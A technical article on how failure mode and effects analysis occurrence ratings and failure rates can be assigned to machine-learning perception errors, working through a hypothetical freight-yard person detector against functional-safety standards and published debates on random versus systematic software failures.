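# Assigning occurrence ratings and failure rates to machine-learning errors

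## What an occurrence rating asks of a machine-learning component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a worksheet method for finding how a product or process can fail before it does. As *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes it, a team lists the failure modes, establishes their causes and effects, ranks them by risk, and then acts on the worst. One column holds the occurrence rating, a score usually from 1 to 10 for how likely a failure cause is. A team rating a pump or a cable can look at how often earlier ones failed, but engineers disagree about whether a trained machine-learning model, such as a camera system that recognises people, can be given a numerical occurrence rating at all.

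### The row and its ratings

Each row of the worksheet records one chain from cause to harm. The failure mode is how an element fails to do its job, the effect is the consequence for the larger system and its user, and the cause is the reason for the failure. In Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, Carl Carlson uses the example of a fictitious power steering pump that should deliver oil at a certain pressure while the engine idles. The failure mode is too little pressure at the outlet. The effect on the driver is heavy steering and possibly an accident, and the cause is that someone specified too thin a fluid.

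The severity rating measures how bad the effect is (10 for the pump), and the occurrence rating measures how likely the cause is (5). A high detection rating means that the failure will probably go undetected, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Many teams multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) includes such a row for a model that processes medical scans before a physician reviews them. The failure mode is a faulty prediction, and the cause is a "non-robust model", meaning one whose predictions small changes in the input can disrupt. The paper rates the failure 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection. The product, 240, is the highest on the worksheet.

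There are clear reasons for the 8 and the 10, since a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment and may go unnoticed. The occurrence rating of 3 has weaker support. The reasoning is that doctored images are not expected and that ordinary variation between scans should not affect the model too much. Mercolli and colleagues use an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, but they don't base the 3 on a measured error rate. In the next step of the same workflow, faulty model output is again listed as a cause, with an occurrence rating of 6. They warn against reusing these generic values and note that such scores are often subjective in real analyses too.

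In a hypothetical example, a driverless vehicle moves trailers around a freight yard, and a camera-based person detector should make it stop when somebody enters its path.

| Source of the row | Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accendo Reliability (fictitious pump) | Outlet pressure too low | Fluid specified too thin | 10 | 5 | not given |
| Mercolli and colleagues (generic scan workflow) | Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 8 | 3 | 10 |
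| Invented yard vehicle | Person in path not detected | Model gives wrong output for the scene | 10 | ? | open |

### What "occurrence" refers to

Carlson defines occurrence as the likelihood that a given cause and the failure mode it leads to will be present in the item during the product's design life, for a design FMEA, or during the production run, for a process FMEA. Most standards attach the rating to the cause. For example, a cable can break because it is made of a material that corrodes or because it is too thin, and a team needs a separate score for each cause to decide which to fix first.

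According to Carlson, a design team bases its occurrence rating on the field history of similar items, the degree of change from earlier designs, and the prevention controls, which are measures taken during development that make the cause less likely. For hardware, the field history is often available. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016) drew on a regulator's inspection data, servicing records and its authors' own field experience.

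Some scales tie scores to frequencies. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) assigns a 9 or 10 to a frequency of 1 in 20 or more, a 7 or 8 to at least 1 in 125, a 5 or 6 to at least 1 in 1,250, and a 1 to one in a million or less. Carlson treats such frequencies only as guidelines and the rating as relative. The later AIAG-VDA handbook, from the American and German car industries, lets teams base the rating on prevention controls instead.

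A commenter on Carlson's article raised a case close to machine learning. A software bug produces the same error every time the program follows the same path, so the commenter asked whether software should always score 10. Carlson thought not. He had seen both high and low ratings for software, and he said the team should ask the usual question of whether the failure mode and cause would be present during the design life. He illustrated the underlying point to another commenter with a brake cable. The team does not rate how likely the cable is to break once somebody has chosen the wrong material.

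That answer works well for a mistake the designers may or may not have made, but it is less useful for a trained model, because the team can be nearly certain that the cause is present.

### Training, testing and test-set error

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. A detector also marks where each object is in the image. Both are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. People draw boxes around the objects in many images and name what each box contains, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the mismatch between the model's outputs and these labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a person looks like. The training examples take the place of a written functional specification, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. Since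 no developer can collect an example of every possible input, this specification always has gaps.

Gaps in the training data are one of several sources of error. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, and annotators misplace bounding boxes. A model may also learn an accidental regularity. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built this way "will never be perfect".

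To find out how imperfect a model is, developers stop adjusting the weights and run it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. Test-set error is the share of this held-out sample on which the output disagrees with the label:

test-set error = number of disagreements ÷ number of examples in the sample

Suppose the hypothetical yard detector is tested on a held-out sample of 5,000 encounters, each with one person entering the vehicle's path, and misses 10 of them. Its test-set error is 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

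*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of that road-vehicle safety standard, gives reasons for caution about entering this number directly in the occurrence column. The number is an estimate with only a statistical guarantee. Even a perfect estimate would describe an infinite run of inputs, while a vehicle in service encounters a finite number and may perform better or worse. Dangerous cases are also often rare, so a sample can contain very few of them.

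A low test-set error also doesn't show how a model performs on inputs close to the tested ones. Mercolli and colleagues trained a model to outline the liver on CT scans, using images from 131 patients. On the test set, its outlines overlapped well with the reference outlines (a score of 0.857, where 1 is perfect). They then changed the value of every pixel in a test image very slightly, each in the direction that increased the model's error, and the predicted outline visibly deteriorated. Nobody in a freight yard is likely to craft such an image, but the experiment shows that a model with a good average score can fail on inputs almost identical to those it was tested on.

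Salay and colleagues found that training can go wrong in ways that ordinary programming cannot, but that every such fault produces the same failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Most software fails this way, so the FMEA columns for failure mode and effect can stay as they are.

### Probability per demand and rate per hour

An occurrence rating can be based on a probability of failure per demand or on a failure rate. A demand is an occasion when the component must give a correct result, and the probability of failure per demand is the chance that it fails on one randomly arising demand. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, usually per operating hour. For the yard vehicle, each encounter is a demand. If people enter its path twice per operating hour (also an invented figure), and if the 0.2% miss rate from the test holds in the yard, the detector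 misses an average of 0.002 × 2 = 0.004 people per hour, or one every 250 hours.

Fault-tree analysts need such numbers directly. They start from an unwanted event, work backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it, and then calculate its probability. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) accepts both kinds of input. A relief valve that may fail to lift when the pressure demands it gets a probability per demand. A component that can fail at any time gets a rate λ, from which the probability of failure within a time t follows:

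P = 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt as long as λt stays below 0.1

The formula assumes a constant rate, which means that the component does not age and the maker has already removed early defects. A safety disk on the Space Shuttle shows the difference between the two inputs. For an external leak, NASA's table multiplies 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour by 217.5 hours to get about 0.0055. For a disk that fails to burst when it should, the table multiplies the same 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ by one.

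Fault-tree calculations need probabilities, so an occurrence rank such as 3 cannot be used in them. In the fault tree that Mercolli and colleagues drew for their scan workflow, a faulty model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise it. An analyst multiplies the probability of a faulty output by the probability that the physicians miss it once it occurs.

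Assessors who check a safety function against a numerical target are in a similar position. For equipment that stands by until a hazard arises, the target is often an average probability of failure on demand. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* gives the usual formula for a single component as λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the period over which the assessor averages. The probability that the component has already failed undetected rises from zero to about λτ over that period, so it averages about λτ/2.

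FMEA teams can work with a rough score, but they have to know what they are scoring. The invented detector misses 1 encounter in 500, which earns a 5 or 6 on the frequency scale quoted above. Over a design life of 10,000 operating hours, the same detector has 20,000 encounters and misses about 40 people. Practically every vehicle will then show the failure at some point, so Carlson's definition, which refers to the design life, points towards a 10.

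### Why a resistor is easier

Failure rates apply most naturally to electronic parts. The US military resistor specification *MIL-PRF-39005G* grades parts by failure rate, from 1.0 down to 0.001 percent per 1,000 hours, which is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Models for predicting such rates are based largely on field data. *Reliability Assessment of Critical Electronic Components* (Denson, 1992) fitted formulas for resistors and other parts mainly to military maintenance records, supplemented by warranty records and other data.

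*Electronic Parts Reliability Data* (Fields, Massett and colleagues, 2024) contains 1.2 million field records on more than 104,000 components. For a military system, the compilers build a parts list, match the reported failures to it, check that each replaced part had really failed, and establish how many hours the parts had run. They then divide failures by part hours to get the failure rate.

The division makes sense because resistors of one type are similar but not identical. They have slightly different manufacturing flaws, are exposed to different heat and load, and degrade until they fail at different times. By observing many of them for long enough, engineers can learn something about the next one made.

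Copies of a trained model do not vary like that. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same weights, so the same image produces the same output in all of them, apart from small numerical differences between processors. If one copy misses a person crouching beside a trailer at dusk, a thousand copies given the identical image will miss that person too, and the thousand misses count as one observation. The weights also do not wear out, so the detector is the same after 10,000 hours as when it left the laboratory.

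Only the scene in front of the camera varies from hour to hour, so a rate such as 1 in 500 depends on both the detector and the yard. If the operator moves the vehicle to a yard with worse lighting, the rate can change even though the detector stays the same. A fleet still provides evidence because vehicles in different places encounter different scenes, but that evidence is about which scenes occur and which of them cause the model to fail.

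An earlier detector's failure history may also be a poor guide to a retrained one, because training can produce a different model even when the training data stay the same, as Salay and colleagues point out. The conversion λτ/2 also fits badly because it applies to a component that works until it breaks and then stays broken, whereas a detector can miss one person and find the next.

Hardware failure rates can be unreliable too. Fields and colleagues list the weaknesses of their own data: inaccurate operating hours, incomplete maintenance logs, and unrecorded stresses. Better parts tend to go into harsher environments, which makes it hard to separate the effects of quality and environment. Extrapolation can cause larger errors. The National Academies' *Appendix D* reports that engineers once extended a military handbook's model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips and got a predicted mean time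 between failures of 13 seconds. But even when a resistor's failure rate is badly wrong, people at least agree on what would make it right.

Before rating a trained model, analysts have to agree on what the rating measures. They first need to decide whether a failure rate is meaningful for errors that repeat exactly whenever the input does, which is related to the dispute over whether such errors are random or systematic. If it is, they need to define what counts as a failure and the unit of exposure. They can then decide whether to base the rating on development controls or test data. If they use test data, they also need to consider whether the labels are right, how much a finite sample can prove, and whether the result holds in real operating conditions. They then need to address failures too rare for ordinary testing, the hourly failure rate of the complete perception function, and the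 corrections that service experience will require.

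## Deciding whether machine-learning errors are random or systematic

Suppose the yard detector misses people who walk through a particular gate each afternoon, when the sun is low behind them. The weakness is in the model's weights, so it persists and affects every vehicle in the fleet. But nobody can predict exactly when someone will walk through the gate. Some engineers call such misses systematic because of their cause, and many of them conclude that a failure rate makes no sense. Others treat the misses as a random process with an ordinary failure rate, because their timing is unpredictable.

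### How the standards separate the two

IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic control systems, defines random hardware failures and systematic failures. Schäbe quotes the definitions in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*. A random hardware failure happens "at a random point in time" and results from hardware degradation. A systematic failure is "deterministically associated with a certain cause", and only a change to the design, process, operations, documentation or a similar factor can eliminate it.

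A failure can occur at a random time and still be systematic, because the definition of a random failure concerns physical decay and timing, while that of a systematic failure concerns causes and remedies. Schäbe, who writes only about hardware, gives the example of a device that cannot withstand a temperature within its own specification. No part of the device ages, but it fails at random times because the weather reaches that temperature at random times.

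Under the standards, analysts calculate rates only for random failures. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a page by the safety consultancy exida, the committee members assumed that a change in design or procedure would fix a systematic failure for good, so they saw no point in counting it. Schäbe adds that nobody knows how to model systematic failures with probabilities in general, and that for some of them no probability model works. For example, if high voltage from a railway's traction supply reaches equipment that cannot withstand it, the equipment fails instantly, whatever failure rate the laboratory measured. For systematic failures, the standards instead prescribe measures such as quality management, safe design principles and testing, which should make such failures rare enough to neglect beside random ones.

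exida points out that the fixes do not always work. Companies also disagree about which failures are systematic, and some put most of their failures in that class, which makes the calculated failure rate lower than the equipment's true rate. exida recommends counting every failure and also asking whether each one can be prevented in future. If a fix works, the later data will show fewer failures.

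The assumption behind the standards is even weaker for a trained model. Developers release a detector knowing that it misses about 1 person in 500, which is not negligible compared with the failure rate of a resistor.

### Same input, same error

The argument for calling the errors systematic is that copies of a trained model repeat the same errors and do not wear out. Each wrong output therefore results from something in development (the images, the labels, the training procedure), and only a change in development will remove it. This closely fits the IEC definition. Jones (2019) wrote in *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, that learned models are essentially programs, and programs do not always behave as people want.

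Bruce Hunter, another member of the list, agreed that machine-learning failures have a deterministic link to the learning process, the environment and the data, but he thought it too early to dismiss them as just software failures. He added that much depends on whether the developers lock the model after validation or let it keep learning and acquire new faults. Ladkin (2019) replied in *Failure Modes in ML* that he doubted even the determinism, because a network performs trillions of floating-point calculations and he did not believe that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

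A tiny rounding difference between two processors can push a borderline score over the detection threshold, but rounding explains little of the pattern at the gate, where the detector fails afternoon after afternoon. An effect that nobody can trace is still not physical decay, so uncertainty about the cause does not make the misses random hardware failures.

A stronger objection to calling machine-learning errors systematic concerns how they are fixed. Correcting a faulty line of code removes that failure, but when a developer adds low-sun images and retrains, the gate may improve while something else gets worse, and the new model will still make errors somewhere. Under the IEC definition, a change of design eliminates the failure, which may hold for each known error but has never held for all of them together. The word "systematic" still seems defensible, because the same is true of large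 programs and the definition covers one failure and one cause at a time. But the label does not justify assigning no rate, because analysts were allowed to leave systematic failures out of the calculation only on the understanding that few would remain.

### A fixed fault and unpredictable inputs

People have argued for decades about whether failures in conventional software are random or systematic. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list post, Littlewood (2015) reused a passage he had written thirty years earlier. He grants that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows when they will recur, and probability is the way to calculate with that kind of uncertainty. The sequence of failures in use is therefore a random process, and measures such as failure rate and probability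 of failure on demand apply to software as they do to hardware.

Such a rate depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs or conditions that the component encounters in use (a later section covers the weighting). A rate stated without its profile is incomplete.

Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, objected the next day that software either works in its context of use or it doesn't, and that an unpredictable world does not make the software's execution random. He has a point about the program, but Littlewood's claim is about the failures. The yard operator wants to know how often the vehicle will fail to detect a person, and classifying the software as working or not working doesn't provide that frequency.

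E. Douglas Jensen, who works on military systems, raised a more technical objection. He argued that software failures in combat are irregular and depend on one another, so ordinary probability describes them badly. Littlewood replied that "stochastic" only means uncertain in time, and that a complicated system can have a simple failure process. He had once modelled a program as control passing between sub-programs that can fail. When control passes between them much more often than they fail, the program's failures approximate a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant average rate.

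The most detailed criticism is *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), which argues against the Bernoulli process, the usual model for software that answers separate demands. The model assumes that outcomes are independent and that the probability of failure never changes, as with repeated tosses of the same biased coin. One counterexample in the paper is a program with a counter that overflows. It runs correctly 65,535 times and fails with certainty on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

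In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini call the date example a textbook mistake, because tests of date-dependent software must sample all the dates on which it will run. They agree that the Bernoulli model does not suit every system, and they point to more general models for cases where the probability changes. They find the Bernoulli model reasonable for a nuclear reactor's protection system, since a year may pass between two demands. The requirement for the Sizewell B reactor's primary protection system was no more than 1 failure per 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) likewise replies that the counterexamples do not meet the conditions for using the model.

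Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin-toss assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. In the yard, a detector that processes each image separately has no memory either, so the overflowing counter example does not apply to it, though it could apply to a tracker that carries information from one image to the next. The 29 February example is relevant to the detector because low sun also depends on the date and time of day. A team that collects its test images only in the mornings will never see the problem.

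The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the detector misses one person at the gate at four o'clock, it will probably miss the next one there as well. The average rate can still be accurate when errors cluster this way, but any confidence figure that an analyst calculates by treating encounters as independent will be unreliable.

### Charging the errors to the random-failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) go further than Littlewood by proposing to count the model's errors against the allowance that a safety standard already makes for dangerous random failures. They reason that most machine-learning models are statistical models, which an algorithm fits to a sample of data. A different sample would have given different parameters, so the parameters are random, and decisions based on them will be wrong with some probability.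 The standard requires predictable behaviour, and a trained model can be predictable only in a statistical sense. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the software contributes to the random failures, which they call a key difference from ordinary software.

The allowance depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be. A SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail on at most 0.1 of its demands. Braband and Schäbe split this equally between the hardware and the model, 0.05 each.

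They work this through for a toy classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. In each class the numbers follow a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The classifier answers "left" up to a threshold z and "right" above it. If the dangerous error is to call a left object right, its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Nobody knows m_L and σ_L exactly, because the system has to learn them from a sample. So the assessor replaces both with pessimistic confidence limits and allows a probability γ that each limit is wrong. The model's share of the budget then has to cover

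α + 2γ = 0.05, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

For an α of 0.025, the designer must set the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. At SIL 4, the failure probability can be at most 0.0001. The same split leaves 0.000025 for α, which raises the threshold to about 4.06 standard deviations. That far from the mean, the result depends almost entirely on the distribution being normal. Braband and Schäbe say that one cannot assume this, and they pose the same problem with an unknown distribution as a research challenge.

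The budget argument also has a gap, because any chance involved in training ends once the developers freeze the weights. The spread in the parameters then describes how unsure the engineers are about the model, but it does not make the detector's next output random. Any remaining randomness comes from the inputs, so the budget argument depends on Littlewood's argument and the operational profile. The errors also do not meet the IEC definition of a random hardware failure, since nothing has degraded.

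The proposal is still sound as a way to account for failure rates. If the hardware team uses the entire allowed failure rate and nobody counts the model's errors, the complete function will miss its target even though no worksheet shows a problem.

The result for the yard detector depends heavily on the scale. Its miss probability of 0.002 per encounter is well within the 0.05. But IEC 61508 has a separate, hourly scale for functions that face frequent demands, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. On that scale, SIL 1, the lowest level, requires the probability of a dangerous failure to stay below 10⁻⁵ per hour. If every miss counts as dangerous, the detector's 0.004 misses per hour are 400 times that limit.

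Braband and Schäbe offer two ways to avoid the full assessment. A risk analysis may show that the function needs no SIL. If it does need one, a simpler conventional system with the required SIL can check the model's dangerous decisions and block them. For example, a laser scanner might stop the yard vehicle regardless of the camera's output. Braband and Schäbe also mention accumulating failure-free hours in service, but consider the required number of hours hard to reach in practice.

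### A class of their own

Some engineers prefer not to classify these errors as either random or systematic. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for cases where nothing has broken but the function is still inadequate. In this account, a model has insufficiencies, for instance because suitable training data were lacking. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose an insufficiency and produce an erroneous output. If later processing does not catch the error, the system may act unsafely. IEC 61508 and its road-vehicle counterpart, ISO 26262, still cover faults in the processor or in the code that runs the model.

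Burton makes this separation because the usual software methods check for errors such as division by zero. These methods suit the platform that runs the model, but they are poor at finding the limits of what the model has learned. A detector could pass every one of them and still miss people at the gate.

This class needs a number because ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria. Burton proposes a measured failure rate, which is the share of tested inputs on which the model breaks its safety requirement. He calls this rate a proxy. The true rate depends on how often each input occurs in use, which nobody can fully characterise for something as complex as automated driving. His requirements can also limit how errors cluster, for example by capping the number of successive errors or requiring errors to be spread equally across types of input. The gate would break such a requirement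 even if the average over the whole yard looked acceptable.

The IEC definition of a systematic failure already covers errors caused by a shortage of low-sun images, because the shortage is a definite cause and changing the training set is a change of design. Sceptics can therefore fairly argue that the new class is unnecessary as a matter of definition. But the new class requires more evidence. For a systematic failure, the analyst only has to show that the team applied the prescribed measures, whereas Burton's scheme also requires results under the conditions that provoke the error.

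Names for this class of errors are easier to find than methods for estimating its failure rate. Braband and Schäbe mention a proposal by Putzer, from discussions around the German standards body DKE, for a quantity λ_AI that would resemble a hazard rate, but they complain that he does not define it concisely. The term "uncertainty-related failures" is usually associated with the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61. A worksheet that uses the term should include the rule's definition and state how the team measured the rate.

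ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a different distinction, between the model, which holds the information about how to tell inputs apart, and the algorithm that draws conclusions from it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, quotes the report's statement that engineers can often handle the algorithm with the existing principles of IEC 61508, much like other software. So a bug in the code that multiplies the weights is an ordinary systematic fault. This does not settle whether errors that come from the weights, such as the gate problem, have a rate. Ladkin also shows that the distinction does not fit the adaptive flight controllers that NASA tested, in which a neural network helps to produce the commands to the aircraft. TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. A project that follows its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440,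 or the road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800 should take the failure classes from the current text of that document.

### The dispute in aviation

Aviation authorities have long declined to assign failure rates to software. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, states that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, and that safety assessors cannot use rates based on those levels the way they use hardware failure rates. IEC 61508 is more permissive and recommends probabilistic testing.

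Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, asked the System Safety list whether a machine-learning model has failure modes and failure rates. The question had come up in a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE that was drafting guidance for aircraft products containing such models. Pai reported that the committee was split the same way engineers had been over conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published a concept paper that, as Pai read it, accepts both failure modes and failure rates for machine-learning models. He thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

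If a trained model is essentially a program, as Jones remarked in 2019, EASA would need a reason to give it a failure rate and refuse one to other programs. One possible reason is that developers of a model expect a measurable share of wrong outputs from the start, while developers of flight software try to remove every known error before release. This supports treating the two differently in practice, but it doesn't show that Littlewood's argument fails for ordinary code.

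The committee's document has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. Aviation analysts should look for the final text and check how it treats failure rates before relying on the draft or on EASA's earlier paper.

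### What to write about the gate

At two encounters an hour, a vehicle operating 24 hours a day meets 48 people a day. If the detector misses one of them at the gate every afternoon, it misses at least 1 in 48, or about 2%. That is ten times the 0.2% from the test set, so low sun must be less common in the test images than in the yard. The entry depends on whether the misses are classified as random or systematic.

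| Approach | What the analyst can write for the gate | What the entry still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic, without a rate | "Model fails against low sun"; an occurrence rating based on development measures | Some other source if a fault tree calls for a probability |
| Random process (Littlewood) | "At least 1 miss in 48 encounters" | The yard, the traffic and the model version for which it holds |
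| Shared budget (Braband and Schäbe) | The miss probability plus an allowance for estimation error, charged to the target for random failures | The hardware's share, and the right scale (per demand or per hour) |
| Separate class (Burton) | "Insufficiency: detection against glare; triggering condition: low sun at the gate", with a measured rate | An acceptance criterion, and tests under that condition |

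Most of these entries are compatible. The misses have a systematic cause but occur at random times, and an analyst can record both facts as long as no one classifies the misses as random hardware failures. The budget and the separate class both depend on Littlewood's argument, which justifies giving the misses a rate.

But a team can still be wrong to rely on a correct rate. Once the team knows about the gate, the misses there are almost entirely predictable. A person who walks through at four o'clock on a sunny day will almost certainly be missed, even though the average over all hours and all gates is 2%. The gate should have its own row in the worksheet, with a high occurrence rating and an action, such as keeping the vehicle away from it in those hours until a retrained model has passed tests there. A second row can hold the misses whose triggers nobody has found yet, for which a rate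 with a stated operational profile is the best description available. Following exida's advice, the team keeps counting the misses at the gate after the fix and lowers the rating only when the new data show that they have stopped.

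## Defining the failure event and the unit of exposure

If a camera takes ten images a second, a detector has thirty chances to miss a person who spends three seconds in the vehicle's path. An analyst can count missing the person in all thirty images as thirty failures or one, and missing the person in only the twelfth as one failure or none. A miss rate has no clear meaning until the team decides which errors count, how long they must last and where the person must be.

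### Which errors count

A detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, assign the wrong class, or get the position wrong. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) sorts such errors by their effect on the driving decision. Some make the scene look more dangerous than it is and can cause needless braking. Others, such as missing an object or placing it too far away, make the scene look safer than it is. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes the decision. For example, when one car follows another, a distance error matters if the perceived gap is longer than the required safe gap but the real gap is shorter.

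The yard vehicle's worksheet row reads "Person in path not detected". A wrong position therefore counts as this failure if it puts the person outside the path. A wrong class counts if the vehicle brakes only for people, but not if it brakes for any obstacle.

False alarms need their own row, because a designer can nearly always reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier laboratory study with 0% false negatives and 65% false-positive frames for its one participant. The stop rule used only the person's sideways position, not distance, so zero misses was expected as long as that position was accurate.

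The team also has to separate a failure of the detector from a failure of the vehicle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports 25 simulated encounters between a pedestrian and a car with automatic emergency braking. The system detected the pedestrian at the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector's row should count missed pedestrians, which gives zero failures here, rather than the two collisions.

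### How long, and where

Failing to detect an object in a single frame (one image or sensor scan) is often harmless because the next frame follows a fraction of a second later. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) leaves the tester to decide whether such a gap counts as a miss. It also raises the question of delay. If testers timestamp each output with the time the sensor recorded the scene, a detection that came too late for braking looks like a success.

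Braking physics can set the minimum duration of a failure event. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) studied an automated car approaching a stopped one at up to 40 km/h. They found by calculation and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames at 10 frames per second. Their detector feeds a tracker, which links detections over time and drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so the danger starts at 14 missed frames. Some sequences in which the 14 misses are not consecutive are also dangerous.

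*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts a failure when errors occur in 10 out of 15 frames, even if those frames are not consecutive. The 15-frame window corresponds to a reaction time of 0.5 seconds at 30 frames per second. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses an earlier stopped-car scenario and treats a missed detection as hazardous only inside a marked region of interest.

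The hypothetical yard vehicle needs equally definite figures, so the ones below, all invented, replace the rougher ones used so far.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Camera rate | 10 frames per second |
| Length of an encounter | 30 frames (3 seconds), all in the braking zone |
| Encounters | 2 per operating hour |
| Operating life | 8,000 hours, and so 16,000 encounters |
| Failure | At least 5 consecutive missed frames in the braking zone |

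The braking zone is the part of the path where the vehicle must brake at once to stop before reaching a person. The brakes respond directly to the detector, without a tracker, so five missed frames mean half a second without braking. Requiring five consecutive misses is slightly too lenient, because four misses, one detection and four more misses do not count as a failure, although the vehicle has hardly braked for 0.9 seconds. If such patterns appear in the logs, a rule such as 10 misses in 15 frames works better.

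### Choosing the unit

| Unit | Where it suits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Comparing model versions, finding weak conditions | Errors that last for many frames |
| Object (one person followed through a recording) | Finding people whom the detector never sees | Objects that matter very unequally, such as distant ones |
| Encounter | Functions that act on demand, such as braking for a person | Encounters without a clear start and end |
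| Operating hour | Fault trees and hourly safety targets | Sites with different amounts of traffic |
| Mile or kilometre | Comparison with road accident statistics | Vehicles that spend much of their time waiting |

For the yard vehicle, the encounter is the natural unit of exposure, since in each one the vehicle either brakes in time or does not. Miles would be a poor unit because the vehicle can stand still at a loading dock while people walk in front of it.

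Converting a failure rate from one unit of exposure to another requires assumptions. To get a benchmark for human drivers, Oboril and colleagues started with 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019 and 252.8 billion kilometres driven. They needed a rate per hour, so they assumed an average speed of 100 km/h and arrived at one such accident per 130,000 hours.

The unit can also make a result look better than it is. For the stopped-car scenario, Salay and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per frame. Their car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound corresponds to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours.

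### What correlation does to the result

Suppose the yard detector misses 2% of all frames. If each miss were independent of the others, a run of five would be extremely rare. The run can start at the first frame, with probability p⁵, or at any of the next 25 frames if the frame just before it was a hit:

P(failure) ≈ p⁵ × [1 + 25 × (1 − p)] = 0.02⁵ × 25.5 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸

This is about 8 in 100 million per encounter. Over a life of 16,000 encounters, fewer than 1 vehicle in 700 would ever fail.

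Now suppose that in 0.4% of encounters the detector misses the person throughout, perhaps because of low sun or unusual clothing. These encounters contribute 0.4 percentage points to the frame miss rate, and scattered misses contribute the other 1.6. The detector still misses 2% of frames, but its failure probability per encounter is now at least 0.4%, about 50,000 times higher than before. The average vehicle fails to detect 64 people during its life.

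A test set of shuffled single images cannot distinguish these two detectors. The team has to keep the frames of each encounter together and count encounters. (Different recordings can resemble each other as well, which affects how much a test can prove.)

Engineers knew about this problem long before they used trained models for perception. In *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) wrote that successive executions of a program are often not independent. They also considered repeated failures that are harmless individually but together make a mission fail.

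Analysts still assume that images are independent because this gives a simple formula. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the assumption to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. Pai starts from an allowed failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and halves it to get a limit per sign, because an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight. If images are independent, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ as long as the detector misses no more than about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

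Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements, because he derived them from the safety target, but that verification has to use correlated images. Even so, the 10% figure is not a sufficient requirement on its own. A detector that misses 1 sign in 50 in every image, and finds all the others in every image, misses only 2% of images, yet its failure probability per sign is 100 times the target. Pai also sets a direct limit on unconfirmed signs, and a test on whole approaches to signs would reveal this detector's failures.

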